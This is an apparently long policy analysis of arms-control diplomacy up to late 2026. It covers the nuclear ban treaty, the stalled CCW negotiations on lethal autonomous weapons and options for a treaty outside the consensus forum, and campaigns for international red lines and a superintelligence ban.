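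In the same statement, the Arms Control Association, which wants nuclear disarmament, said the treaty had not put adequate pressure on the nuclear powers, citing threats to use the weapons, threats to resume testing and soaring spending. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, leaving them without binding limits for the first time since 1972. More than 12,000 warheads remain, and the UN expects the number to grow. Members of the ban treaty acknowledged much of this in their closing declaration, expressing alarm at the growing reliance on deterrence and the modernisation of arsenals, as Jiji Press reported in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026).

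These trends show that a coalition can write a complete ban, bring it into force and win the support of half the world's governments while the states that have the weapon carry on much as before. They do not prove that the treaty had no effect, because nobody can say how nuclear policy would have developed without it. Russia's war in Ukraine and great-power rivalry might have overwhelmed a modest influence.

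Supporters reply that they never expected nuclear-armed states to move first. In the Harvard Gazette's *One win against weapons could fuel another*, Beatrice Fihn, then head of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, said the aim was to mobilise other states to reject the weapons clearly instead of waiting for "the worst states to start leading". On this view, stigma builds slowly as more countries join and nuclear weapons become harder to defend in public. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch recalled that people had called the landmine ban impossible and then, after it succeeded, dismissed it as a one-off that circumstances had allowed.

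Nine years is too short to refute a prediction about stigma, which might take generations to work. But landmines are a doubtful precedent for that prediction, because governments had begun to give them up before the treaty banning them existed. In 2017, nuclear-armed states were not giving up their weapons in a comparable way. South Africa, which presided over the 2026 conference, dismantled its nuclear arsenal decades before the nuclear ban treaty existed.

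## Autonomous weapons: thirteen years of talks under consensus, 2013 to 2026

### The campaign and its demands

Veterans of the landmine ban were among the first to campaign against autonomous weapons. In London in April 2013, Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, Jody Williams's Nobel Women's Initiative and several other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The coalition's first coordinator, Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, had worked on the landmine campaign in the 1990s. The coalition now calls itself Stop Killer Robots and has more than 250 member organisations.

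*Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), an August briefing for governments by the Stop Killer Robots coalition, asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to require meaningful human control over the use of force. The coalition thought one year was enough to negotiate a treaty, because governments had discussed the subject for over a decade and already had a draft to work from. It cared less about where they negotiated, and said that if some states did not want to take part, the others should go ahead.

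By the campaign's count, 130 countries, about two-thirds of the world's total, supported a binding treaty. Far fewer had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing draft. That group had more than 70 countries, including 66 of the CCW's 128 members, a bare majority.

### From expert meetings to a draft

The CCW took up the subject within months of the campaign's launch. In November 2013 its members agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts the following year, and they held two more in 2015 and 2016, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, to continue the work. Acheson (2017), in *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?*, reported from the group's first session that most states considered a legally binding instrument the best option. But the group worked by consensus,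 so the majority could not start negotiations.

The United States was the most prominent government to disagree. In March 2023 the State Department told Breaking Defense (2023) that it was "not the right time" to negotiate a binding treaty, because states still had basic disagreements. American officials feared that a treaty would prevent the countries that obeyed it from using valuable, even life-saving, technology. They preferred voluntary principles covering every military use of AI.

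In November 2023 the CCW's members adopted wording that both sides could accept. They asked the experts to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" without specifying what kind (UN, 2025). An instrument can be a treaty or a set of voluntary guidelines. The United States itself wrote in 2024 that this mandate "clearly orients" the group's work towards producing an instrument. The experts had until the end of 2026, though the members hoped they would finish a year early, according to the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

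The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it during the talks. He recalls that the group held 30 days of formal sessions and many informal consultations (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, automatic transcript of a September 2026 meeting). A number of states called the draft "a sufficient basis to fulfil the mandate" in a working paper that the UN (2025) circulated. But the December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the warning that nothing had reached consensus "until everything has reached consensus". Any government could therefore still reopen any paragraph in the final week, and some governments did so.

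### What two tiers can mean

During these years most governments that wanted rules came to support the two-tier approach. The first tier forbids weapons that nobody could use lawfully, for example because the user cannot predict what they will attack. The second tier permits other autonomous weapons but limits what they may attack, where and for how long, and calls for people to be able to intervene. France, Germany and five other European countries proposed a version in 2022. Defence ministries find the two-tier approach easier to accept than a general ban because many already own weapons with some autonomy, such as missile defences.

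Governments agreed more on this structure than on what belonged in it. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft articles submitted that year by the United States, Britain and eight other countries, including Japan, Poland and South Korea. Their title described prohibitions and other measures "on the basis of international humanitarian law", the existing law of war. The first tier would then mostly repeat what is already illegal, so a government could endorse two tiers and still oppose any new prohibition. The ICRC and the campaign want the first tier to add new prohibitions, above all a ban on weapons that target people. The ICRC's legal adviser Georgia Hinds said in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm crosses "a moral red line", which better technology cannot fix.

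The Oslo Declaration on cluster munitions had also left the banned category undefined, but its signatories had committed to a binding ban by a fixed date. The CCW's members had made no such commitment on autonomous weapons.

### The report of September 2026

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. They described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention, with potentially fatal results. They excluded cases in which the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and when to strike it, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents.

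The measures they agreed on resemble the second tier. Armies should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command and limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation. People should be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Governments should guard against biased data and AI models and automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's judgement too readily. People remain responsible for using the weapon.

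Very little of the first tier remains in the report. The ICRC pointed out in a working paper that the experts had failed to agree on prohibitions or restrictions and had only confirmed general principles of the law of war. A ban on autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably had broad support, but the experts left it out of the final version. They had not seriously considered the campaign's main demand, a ban on weapons that target people.

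Austria told the September meeting that "a few delegations" had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that the group had deleted important paragraphs. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, writes that the American and Russian delegations pushed to weaken the report. He quotes a person familiar with the talks who described "death by a thousand paper cuts" to the Washington Post.

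In den Bosch called the same report "a monumental result". He had some grounds for this, since the United States, Russia and China had accepted a common description of the weapon, while the states in the Oslo Process had no agreed definition until near the end. But a government can accept a description more easily when nothing binding depends on it yet.

### The vote in New York

The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, decides by vote. On 29 October 2026 it passed a resolution asking the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems", as Løvold (2026) reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against.

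The result shows how isolated opponents of negotiations were, but it overstates support for a treaty. The resolution called only for an instrument, which might be voluntary, so a government could vote for it without wanting to be bound. This probably explains part of the gap between the 163 votes and the 130 countries the campaign counts as supporters of binding rules.

### Where the main military powers stand

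Russia and the United States oppose binding rules for similar reasons. Russia told the September meeting that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm caused by war, and that each state should decide for itself how to keep humans in control. In a working paper of 4 November, the United States also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. But the United States was willing to write voluntary guidelines, while Russia wanted the expert group to remain "a forum for discussions".

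China abstained in New York. Since 2018 it has supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but not on developing them. It defines unacceptable weapons very narrowly, as lethal systems that run without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and change their own behaviour by learning. Armies have little reason to want such a weapon, so a ban on China's terms might affect almost nothing they plan to build. At the September meeting the Chinese delegate supported developing rules within the CCW and asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone.

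India has long considered a binding treaty premature. It voted against the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but was not among the five opponents in October 2026. It has continued to take part in the expert talks and submitted its own paper in 2025. Pakistan, its rival, proposed elements of a legal instrument in 2024 and told the November conference that the CCW's credibility depended on what the conference decided.

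Britain has stayed close to the American position on the law but has not voted with the United States. In September it praised the experts' report and said the CCW was "uniquely suited" to the subject. It asked for a mandate that could win broad support but did not call for negotiations. The British public may be keener than the government. In an October survey for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, 94 per cent of British respondents supported international controls on AI weapons.

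France and Germany have done more to shape possible rules. They helped propose the two-tier approach, and in 2025 they and nine other European countries submitted a paper on the "human element" (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). They did not vote against the October resolution, but they also did not join the seven countries that proposed a fast negotiation.

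Ukraine's interests are clearer than its diplomatic position. It is fighting a Russian invasion in which autonomous weapons are already in use, and Russia rejects new rules. A treaty that bound Ukraine but not Russia would recreate the imbalance Ukraine complains of under the landmine ban. Even so, Ukraine was not among the five countries that voted no.

### Three plans for the November conference

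The CCW's members hold a review conference about every five years, and at the seventh they had to decide what the experts would do next. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. By early November governments had three plans to choose from.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama submitted the most ambitious proposal in October. They wanted the experts to negotiate a new protocol during 2027 and deliver a draft before the end of that year. All except Panama had helped lead at least one of the earlier negotiations on landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. The seven states argued that the members should settle the remaining disagreements by negotiating instead of holding another round of discussion.

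On 23 October Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the conference's committee on the subject, proposed a draft mandate with the same goal but a slower timetable, calling for a protocol by 2028. The American working paper, which appeared twelve days later, argued for a voluntary instrument because governments could apply it at once, without parliamentary ratification, and revise it as technology changed. Under this plan the experts would finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next review conference in 2031, eighteen years after the CCW took up the subject.

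The figures in this table come from 日本時事新聞, which compared the proposals with the decision that the conference eventually took.

| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Peru | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A voluntary instrument | First version by end of 2029 | 10 a year |
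| Decision | An instrument of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The conference adopted the deadline proposed by Peru and the amount of meeting time proposed by the United States, so the experts will meet for fewer days over two years than the seven states wanted in one year.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda, as it had at the expert meeting of March 2022. It also objected to the rules of procedure, and this forced the organisers to cancel some formal meetings. The members never adopted either document. They could not formally review the CCW, which is the purpose of these conferences, and they dropped the opening part of their final declaration.

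Most of the bargaining took place in private. The fullest account is Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and relies partly on what delegates told him in the corridors. Early in the week, a clear majority backed Peru's proposal and about a dozen states supported the one-year deadline. Løvold then traces how the wording changed.

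| When | Main wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | A "protocol"; then a partly binding instrument "with the presumption of a protocol"; then the same without that presumption |
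| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Every deletion removed a commitment. Dropping the word "protocol" meant giving up agreement on the legal form, because a protocol is a treaty. The alternative that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", came from the 2023 mandate and would have left the experts roughly where they had been for three years. Russia objected to "prohibitions and restrictions", and so would not let the members promise, even in principle, the kind of rule that the CCW exists to make. The treaty's full name is the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons.

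Supporters of a treaty conceded mostly on the instrument's legal status and tried to keep the word "negotiate", which may have been a mistake. According to Løvold, the head of the Russian delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind. If that was true, calling the protocol an "instrument" could not have satisfied Russia, although it may have helped with the United States.

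Other reports support the main points of this account. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that diplomats described hours of argument over a handful of words, and that Russia's opposition weakened the result. The final document does not name the governments that objected, so the official record will not show who removed which phrase.

### What the experts must do by 2028

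The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday. The members endorsed the September report and told the experts to write an instrument based on it. The instrument is to set out how the existing law of war applies to autonomous weapons and how armies can follow it. The experts must also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing. Their report, due at the members' annual meeting in 2028, must recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether to adopt it as a binding protocol.

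The group will meet in Geneva from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and for another ten days in 2028. It must still work and adopt its report by consensus.

This goes further than the 2023 mandate, which only required the experts to agree on elements. But it is weaker than the mandate the CCW's members adopted on cluster munitions in 2007, when even Russia and China agreed to "negotiate a proposal". Those talks ended in 2011 without a protocol.

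### Can the mandate still lead to a treaty?

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, told Reuters it showed diplomacy could "still deliver concrete results" in a divided world. A statement from his foreign ministry, reprinted in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, ABC News reported. A diplomat from a country that wanted a treaty told Reuters the result was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

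The case for optimism is that the experts must now draft a complete instrument and say whether it should be binding, so governments will have to address its legal form in 2028. The American plan would have ruled out a treaty from the start and taken until 2031. Most members can also use the next two years to restore the prohibitions that were dropped in September.

Campaigners thought the mandate had little value. Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, called it "an empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years without a meaningful solution. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, called the outcome a "damp squib" and questioned whether the present forum could work at all. The ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

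The mandate does not rule out a treaty, but the campaigners' reading seems more accurate. A protocol would need consensus among the experts in 2028 and then among the CCW's members, and neither the United States nor Russia has suggested that it might change its position. In September the two governments had already cut a text that carried no binding obligations, and they have more reason to resist one that might become law.

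Russia's resistance is still somewhat puzzling, because a CCW protocol binds only the states that join it. Russia could have let the others negotiate and adopt a protocol, then stayed out. It may have feared the stigma a treaty might create, or wanted to avoid a precedent or keep control of the talks.

Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots had told governments to reject any mandate that did not aim at a protocol, calling such a mandate "a meaningless waste of resources". The governments accepted one anyway. The expert group's existing mandate was about to expire, so refusing would have left the CCW with no agreed work on autonomous weapons. But accepting puts any government that wants to negotiate elsewhere at a disadvantage, because until 2028 opponents can say that talks on the matter are already under way in Geneva. Opponents could say the same about cluster munitions from November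 2007, and it did not stop the Oslo Process, but Norway had by then been running that process for nine months.

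## Ways for an autonomous weapons treaty to leave the consensus forum

### Two failed conferences and no departure

Governments took landmines out of the CCW after a disappointing review conference in 1996, and cluster munitions after another in 2006. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have stayed after two such conferences. At the first, in December 2021, the Non-Aligned Movement, speaking for more than 100 mostly developing countries, described an "urgent need" for a binding instrument, according to Human Rights Watch. Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States opposed one, and the members instead told their experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Five years later, the experts' new task is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

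The earlier departures followed months of preparation. Eight governments had been meeting campaigners since January 1996, and Norway spent much of 2006 looking for partners, so each group had a network ready when the Geneva talks failed. Nobody seems to have prepared in the same way for November 2026. The seven governments that wanted the fastest negotiations asked for a CCW protocol. Ministers at a New York forum that September also called for talks inside the CCW, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The institute co-sponsored the forum with six governments and several organisations.

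Waiting has also looked reasonable from one year to the next because the CCW kept taking small steps, such as the guiding principles of 2019 and the drafting mandate of 2023. Support for the draft then grew quickly, from 42 countries that called it a sufficient basis for negotiations in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A diplomat could easily have believed that one more year would settle the matter, even though one opponent can block agreement under the consensus rule and extra supporters don't help much unless the opponents give way. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the campaign counted only about a dozen opponents in November 2026.

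Some governments that had spent years demanding progress in the CCW told Human Rights Watch privately in 2022 that walking out might look like bad faith. States had just put forward three proposals: voluntary principles from a group led by the United States, a British plan for a manual on existing law, and a draft protocol from other states, the only one of the three that would have been legally binding.

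### The 2022 case for leaving

Human Rights Watch answered those governments in the same report, which is still the fullest argument for negotiating outside the CCW. It blamed the deadlock on the CCW's lack of a common purpose, decisions by vote, deadlines and inclusivity, all of which a new process could have.

Delegates at an expert meeting in July 2022 lacked a common purpose. Most had come to discuss limits on autonomous weapons, while Russia, India and the United States argued that such weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Russia added that machines do not panic, and Cuba replied that panic may be a useful human quality. Human Rights Watch concluded that governments with such different aims cannot draft rules together. It wanted the governments that accept the goal of limits to have a process that others could join later.

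It argues for voting partly because a delegation that others can outvote has a reason to compromise early, so the rule can help even if no vote is held. A veto is also more useful to a great power, which can block a text with few consequences, than to a small state, which might alienate allies it depends on.

The July meeting also illustrated the other two complaints. Delegates could not agree on whether to meet for ten or twenty days the following year, whereas the landmine, cluster munitions and nuclear treaties each took seven to fifteen months to negotiate. Russia and India tried to stop a non-governmental organisation from commenting on the draft report. Many governments, including the United States, defended its right to speak, and the chair let it continue.

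A new forum could have a voting rule, a deadline and a seat for campaigners from its first day, but it could not give governments that disagree a common purpose. The governments that negotiated the Ottawa and Oslo treaties had a common purpose largely because the firmest opponents stayed away or only observed. This meant negotiating without some of the countries whose conduct mattered most.

### Legitimacy, duplication and absent powers

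Human Rights Watch also expected objections from some governments that feared a treaty made outside the UN would carry less authority. It replied that UN agencies had taken part in the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, and that the UN Secretary-General, as depositary of both treaties, keeps the official record of who has joined or left. It also argued that states had accepted the two treaties at least as widely as the CCW. This is true of the landmine treaty, which has 162 members against the CCW's 128. The cluster munitions convention has only 112, although that is about as many as a typical CCW protocol.

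Human Rights Watch responded to concerns about duplicating the Geneva talks by saying that work there could continue. The CCW members' 2019 guiding principles call the convention "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which leaves room for other frameworks. CCW members also kept negotiating on cluster munitions throughout the Oslo Process, which supports Human Rights Watch's response.

The absence of the great powers is a harder objection to answer. More than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions took part in the Oslo Process, as did two-thirds of those that had produced or used them. Human Rights Watch even counted the nuclear powers' boycott of the 2017 nuclear ban treaty negotiations as an advantage, because it removed opposition to ambitious provisions, but the boycott also limited the treaty's reach. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably attract some countries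 that own them, though Russia and the United States seem unlikely to be among the first to join.

Human Rights Watch also denied that a separate process would neglect security. It said that supporters of a treaty worry about security too, citing Sri Lanka's 2015 warning that autonomous weapons could speed up wars and destabilise whole regions. A treaty could also cover development and production, while the existing law of war deals mainly with use. This is a fair answer to a government that fears a general arms race, but a weaker one to a government that fears a particular neighbour that will not sign.

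### Three routes

Supporters of a treaty could avoid the consensus rule by holding their own conferences, getting a mandate from the UN General Assembly, or staying in the CCW and voting.

| | Stand-alone process | General Assembly mandate | Vote inside the CCW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act first | A government willing to host and lead | Sponsors of a resolution | A majority of members |
| Who can take part | States that accept the goal | All UN members | All states, if members call a special conference |
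| Precedent | Landmines, cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | None for a protocol |
| Missing in December 2026 | A host | A resolution to start negotiations | Agreement that a vote would be valid |

A stand-alone process would follow the steps of the Ottawa and Oslo Processes, from a champion state's first invitation to a final conference for states that had endorsed the goal. It would need funding, including for the travel of delegates from poorer countries. The UN Development Programme helped Norway run a fund for that purpose.

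Control of the text matters as much as money. Drafts in UN negotiations often contain every competing phrase in square brackets, and delegates then argue about which brackets to remove. The core group of the Oslo Process avoided brackets by incorporating suggestions after each conference and circulating a clean draft. By contrast, Løvold reported that in Geneva in November 2026, every operative part of the proposed mandate was in brackets by Thursday evening.

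The General Assembly route starts with a resolution that convenes a conference. For nuclear weapons, 138 states first voted in 2015 to set up a working group, which recommended the negotiations that the Assembly approved a year later. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty might skip that step, since the CCW's experts have already produced a text. The UN would provide a recognised venue, and no government would have to lead alone.

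But any UN member could attend negotiations held under the General Assembly, and opponents of an autonomous weapons treaty might come and propose amendments instead of staying away, as the nuclear powers did when the nuclear ban treaty was negotiated. The Assembly's procedures can also shut out campaigners, as they did in the final talks on that treaty. Human Rights Watch, which otherwise recommends this route, called that "a serious omission".

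The remaining route is to vote inside the CCW, which two political scientists in Germany recommended in 2021. They argued that a vote could restore the convention's original purpose of producing rules on new weapons. It would also keep the subject in the forum most governments prefer.

Calling a conference on a new protocol would be easier than adopting one. Article 8 of the CCW requires the Secretary-General to convene a conference if a majority of the 128 members, and at least 18, ask for it. The 66 members that were ready in September 2026 to negotiate on the existing draft would be just enough. But the treaty does not make clear how the conference may adopt a protocol, and if it held a vote, opponents would say the vote was invalid. If supporters chose a two-thirds rule to give the result more legitimacy, they would need 86 votes with all members voting, 20 more than the 66.

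Supporters of strong treaties also have a reason to be wary of voting. The governments that stopped the weak protocol on cluster munitions in 2011 were a minority, so the other members could have adopted it under a simple majority rule, though not under a two-thirds rule.

Nobody seems to have tried a vote in November 2026, and without agreed rules of procedure any vote would have been easy to challenge.

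### Was it too early, and is it still?

The political scientists who proposed voting in the CCW also thought it was too early to leave it. Only 30 members then supported the campaign's call for a ban, far below the third of all states at which norms tend to start spreading. No government had come forward to lead the effort. Norway and Canada, which had led the earlier processes, had been fairly quiet, and Austria was the only European Union member among the 30. Most of the group were developing countries, and they had not formed a coalition with Western states.

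Low initial support is a weaker objection to leaving the consensus forum than it seems. Only 25 states backed Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions in November 2006, yet the Oslo Process opened three months later. Those 25 included several European governments with some military strength, and Norway was ready to host, so the group's composition probably mattered more than its size.

By 2026 the campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty. Belgium and Ireland had joined Austria among the seven governments leading the push, alongside three from Latin America. Løvold reported that in October Norway asked for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations".

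Support had also become visible outside the CCW, to which about a third of the world's countries do not belong. In December 2024 the General Assembly called for open consultations in New York, as Klare reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* (2024). The consultations, held on 12 and 13 May 2025 with 96 states present, were the first international meeting specifically on autonomous weapons at the UN in New York, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Dynamic UNGA meeting demonstrates a clear need for all states*. Delegates discussed ethics, human rights and security as well as the law of war. Reaching Critical Will's *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support* (2025) reported that most participating states strongly supported a binding treaty.

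The Assembly had designed the consultations to keep them from starting a forum shift. Its resolution, which UNODA reproduces, required them to proceed "in full complementarity with" the CCW's expert group and to support the group's mandate. Their task was to improve understanding and did not include drafting.

Later resolutions also left the subject with the CCW. In November 2025, 156 states in the First Committee asked the CCW to finish its elements of an instrument, with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted that year's resolution by 164 votes to six, with seven abstentions, according to the record of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee's 2026 resolution again asked the CCW to act. The Assembly has therefore had enough votes, at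 least on paper, to convene its own negotiations, but has used them to send the subject back to the CCW. Many of those governments may have voted yes because the resolutions kept the subject there.

The lack of a champion is still a good objection, because no government has publicly offered to host negotiations outside the CCW. Austria comes closest to filling the role. It hosted an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in 2024 and helped lead all three of the earlier treaty negotiations.

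### Why many allies of the United States prefer Geneva

At the 2025 consultations, Australia spoke for 21 governments that opposed leaving the consensus forum (Australian Mission to the United Nations, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 2025). They said that a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards". They argued that the group already had the military, technical and legal expertise and offered the best chance of a result that every state could accept. Countries outside the CCW could attend as observers.

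All 21 are allies of the United States, and 18 belong to NATO. They include Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They also include Canada, which launched the Ottawa Process, and Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, which have all since left the landmine treaty. Norway, Austria, Belgium and Ireland are not on the list.

Russia probably explains some of the governments' caution, although they did not mention it. A country that has just left one humanitarian treaty because its neighbour never joined is unlikely to want another that the same neighbour would stay out of. Allies of the United States must also consider how a treaty would affect fighting alongside American forces, a problem that the cluster munitions negotiators solved only at the end of their talks.

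The argument about universal acceptance has weakened since May 2025. Eighteen months later, Russia rejected even the word "negotiate". The experts may still produce a text that everyone accepts, but it will have to satisfy governments that want no new law.

These countries prefer to stay in the CCW, but they might join negotiations elsewhere if others left. Britain also preferred the CCW for cluster munitions, yet it joined the Oslo Process, partly because that process would set rules with or without it. No such process exists for autonomous weapons. Potential hosts may be waiting for a few large European countries to show interest, while those countries have no reason to commit until someone invites them.

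### Is there a middle ground?

Some researchers think that treating the choice as a treaty or nothing is part of the problem. Blanchard calls this a "ban or bust" mentality in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. He and a colleague at SIPRI found that policymakers were considering many options, including political commitments, guidance on existing law and continued dialogue. The policymakers also differed over how strict the rules should be and whether they should address human rights and security as well as the laws of war.

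Blanchard describes a disagreement about pace that is often hard to see in the public debate. Some officials want a complete set of rules at once because they fear that a modest agreement would use up the political will for a better one. Others think even a non-binding text can change behaviour and help lead to law. Governments may therefore agree on more than they realise, though Blanchard admits that the variety of views could also make agreement harder. He wants states to be more open about their positions so that they can find out how much they agree.

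The November conference was a partial test of this idea. Russia refused the supporters' last offer, negotiations on an instrument whose legal status was left open, which was close to the middle ground Blanchard has in mind. Three weeks earlier, 163 states had voted for much the same thing. The common ground seems to be real, but a consensus forum cannot act on it while one government refuses. Blanchard's evidence therefore supports leaving the forum, perhaps more than he intended. A coalition that began with a narrower or partly voluntary agreement might keep many more of the 163 states than one that offered only a complete ban.

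### Since 21 November

Calls to use another forum began within hours of the conference's end. That day, the Future of Life Institute urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". It seems to have meant the General Assembly, though it did not say so. Løvold wrote that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons would now have to pursue rules outside the CCW.

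*UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports the personal view of Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification and security policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, that the states most committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to work elsewhere if the CCW stayed blocked. He thought an equivalent of the Oslo Process would depend on the results of the 2027–2028 talks and on whether the majority had the will to act. Rauf named no government that might host such a process, and none had come forward by early December.

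A coalition would not have to wait for those results. If a government opened a stand-alone process in January 2027 and it took fifteen months, as the one on cluster munitions did, the treaty would be ready in April 2028, before the experts' final report is due. The General Assembly's First Committee normally takes up disarmament resolutions in October. A resolution passed in late 2027 could produce a treaty by the summer of 2028 if the negotiations went as quickly as those on nuclear weapons. If the coalition waited for the annual meeting at the end of 2028 before starting a stand-alone process, the treaty would probably not be ready until early 2030.

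## Frontier AI: the campaigns and the forums open to them

Unlike campaigners against autonomous weapons, people who want international limits on frontier AI have no draft text to argue over and no forum they could leave. Their three efforts that most closely resemble the disarmament campaigns are the Global Call for AI Red Lines, the Statement on Superintelligence, and the recruitment of legislators by the advocacy group ControlAI. All three found prominent supporters quickly, but by early December 2026 no government had opened treaty negotiations in response.

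### The Red Lines call

Two non-profit groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. Its signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines, meaning uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous ever to permit. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Some signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, work for companies that the red lines would restrict. Chinese signatories include the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the AI company Z.ai.

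The organisers leave the definition of the red lines to scientists and diplomats, and do not endorse any particular one. Their examples include bans on AI control over nuclear launches, on autonomous weapons, and on systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission.

They cite the landmine treaty as proof that "determined coalitions of middle powers and civil society" can make binding rules without the largest military powers. They also cite the treaties on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and the ozone layer, which the great powers joined. Those are better precedents for several of their own examples, such as a ban on self-replicating AI, which would do little good if the leading developers' governments stayed out of it.

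The organisers hoped that governments would endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN meeting in July would produce a fuller list. They also hoped that by the end of the year either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing ministers would start them. Neither meeting seems to have produced a list. Global Partners Digital, a campaign group, was still asking which forum could make progress on red lines when it wrote *The AI Governance Void* (2026), two weeks after the India summit.

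The organisers have had more success in getting people to talk. In six months they held six workshops in five countries, and they have met diplomats from more than twenty countries. Participants at every workshop named the same six dangers: help with making weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and harm to children. In September 2026 the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But agreeing on the dangers is still far from agreeing on what to prohibit, and the campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline.

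### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, makes one demand, a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

The signatories are unusually varied. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, and counted more than 50,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Newsletter November 2025* (2025) reported more than 120,000, just over a month after the launch.

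The demand is weaker than the landmine treaty's in one respect. Treaty members promised never to use mines, whereas this prohibition would end once its two conditions were met. The statement does not specify who would judge when that had happened.

Legislators in two countries have since proposed bans, according to *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an American bill that would create a federal agency to enforce a ban, and would pause advanced AI development until the agency had rules in place. Congress has not passed it. In Britain, more than 70 members of Parliament asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban,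 No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026).

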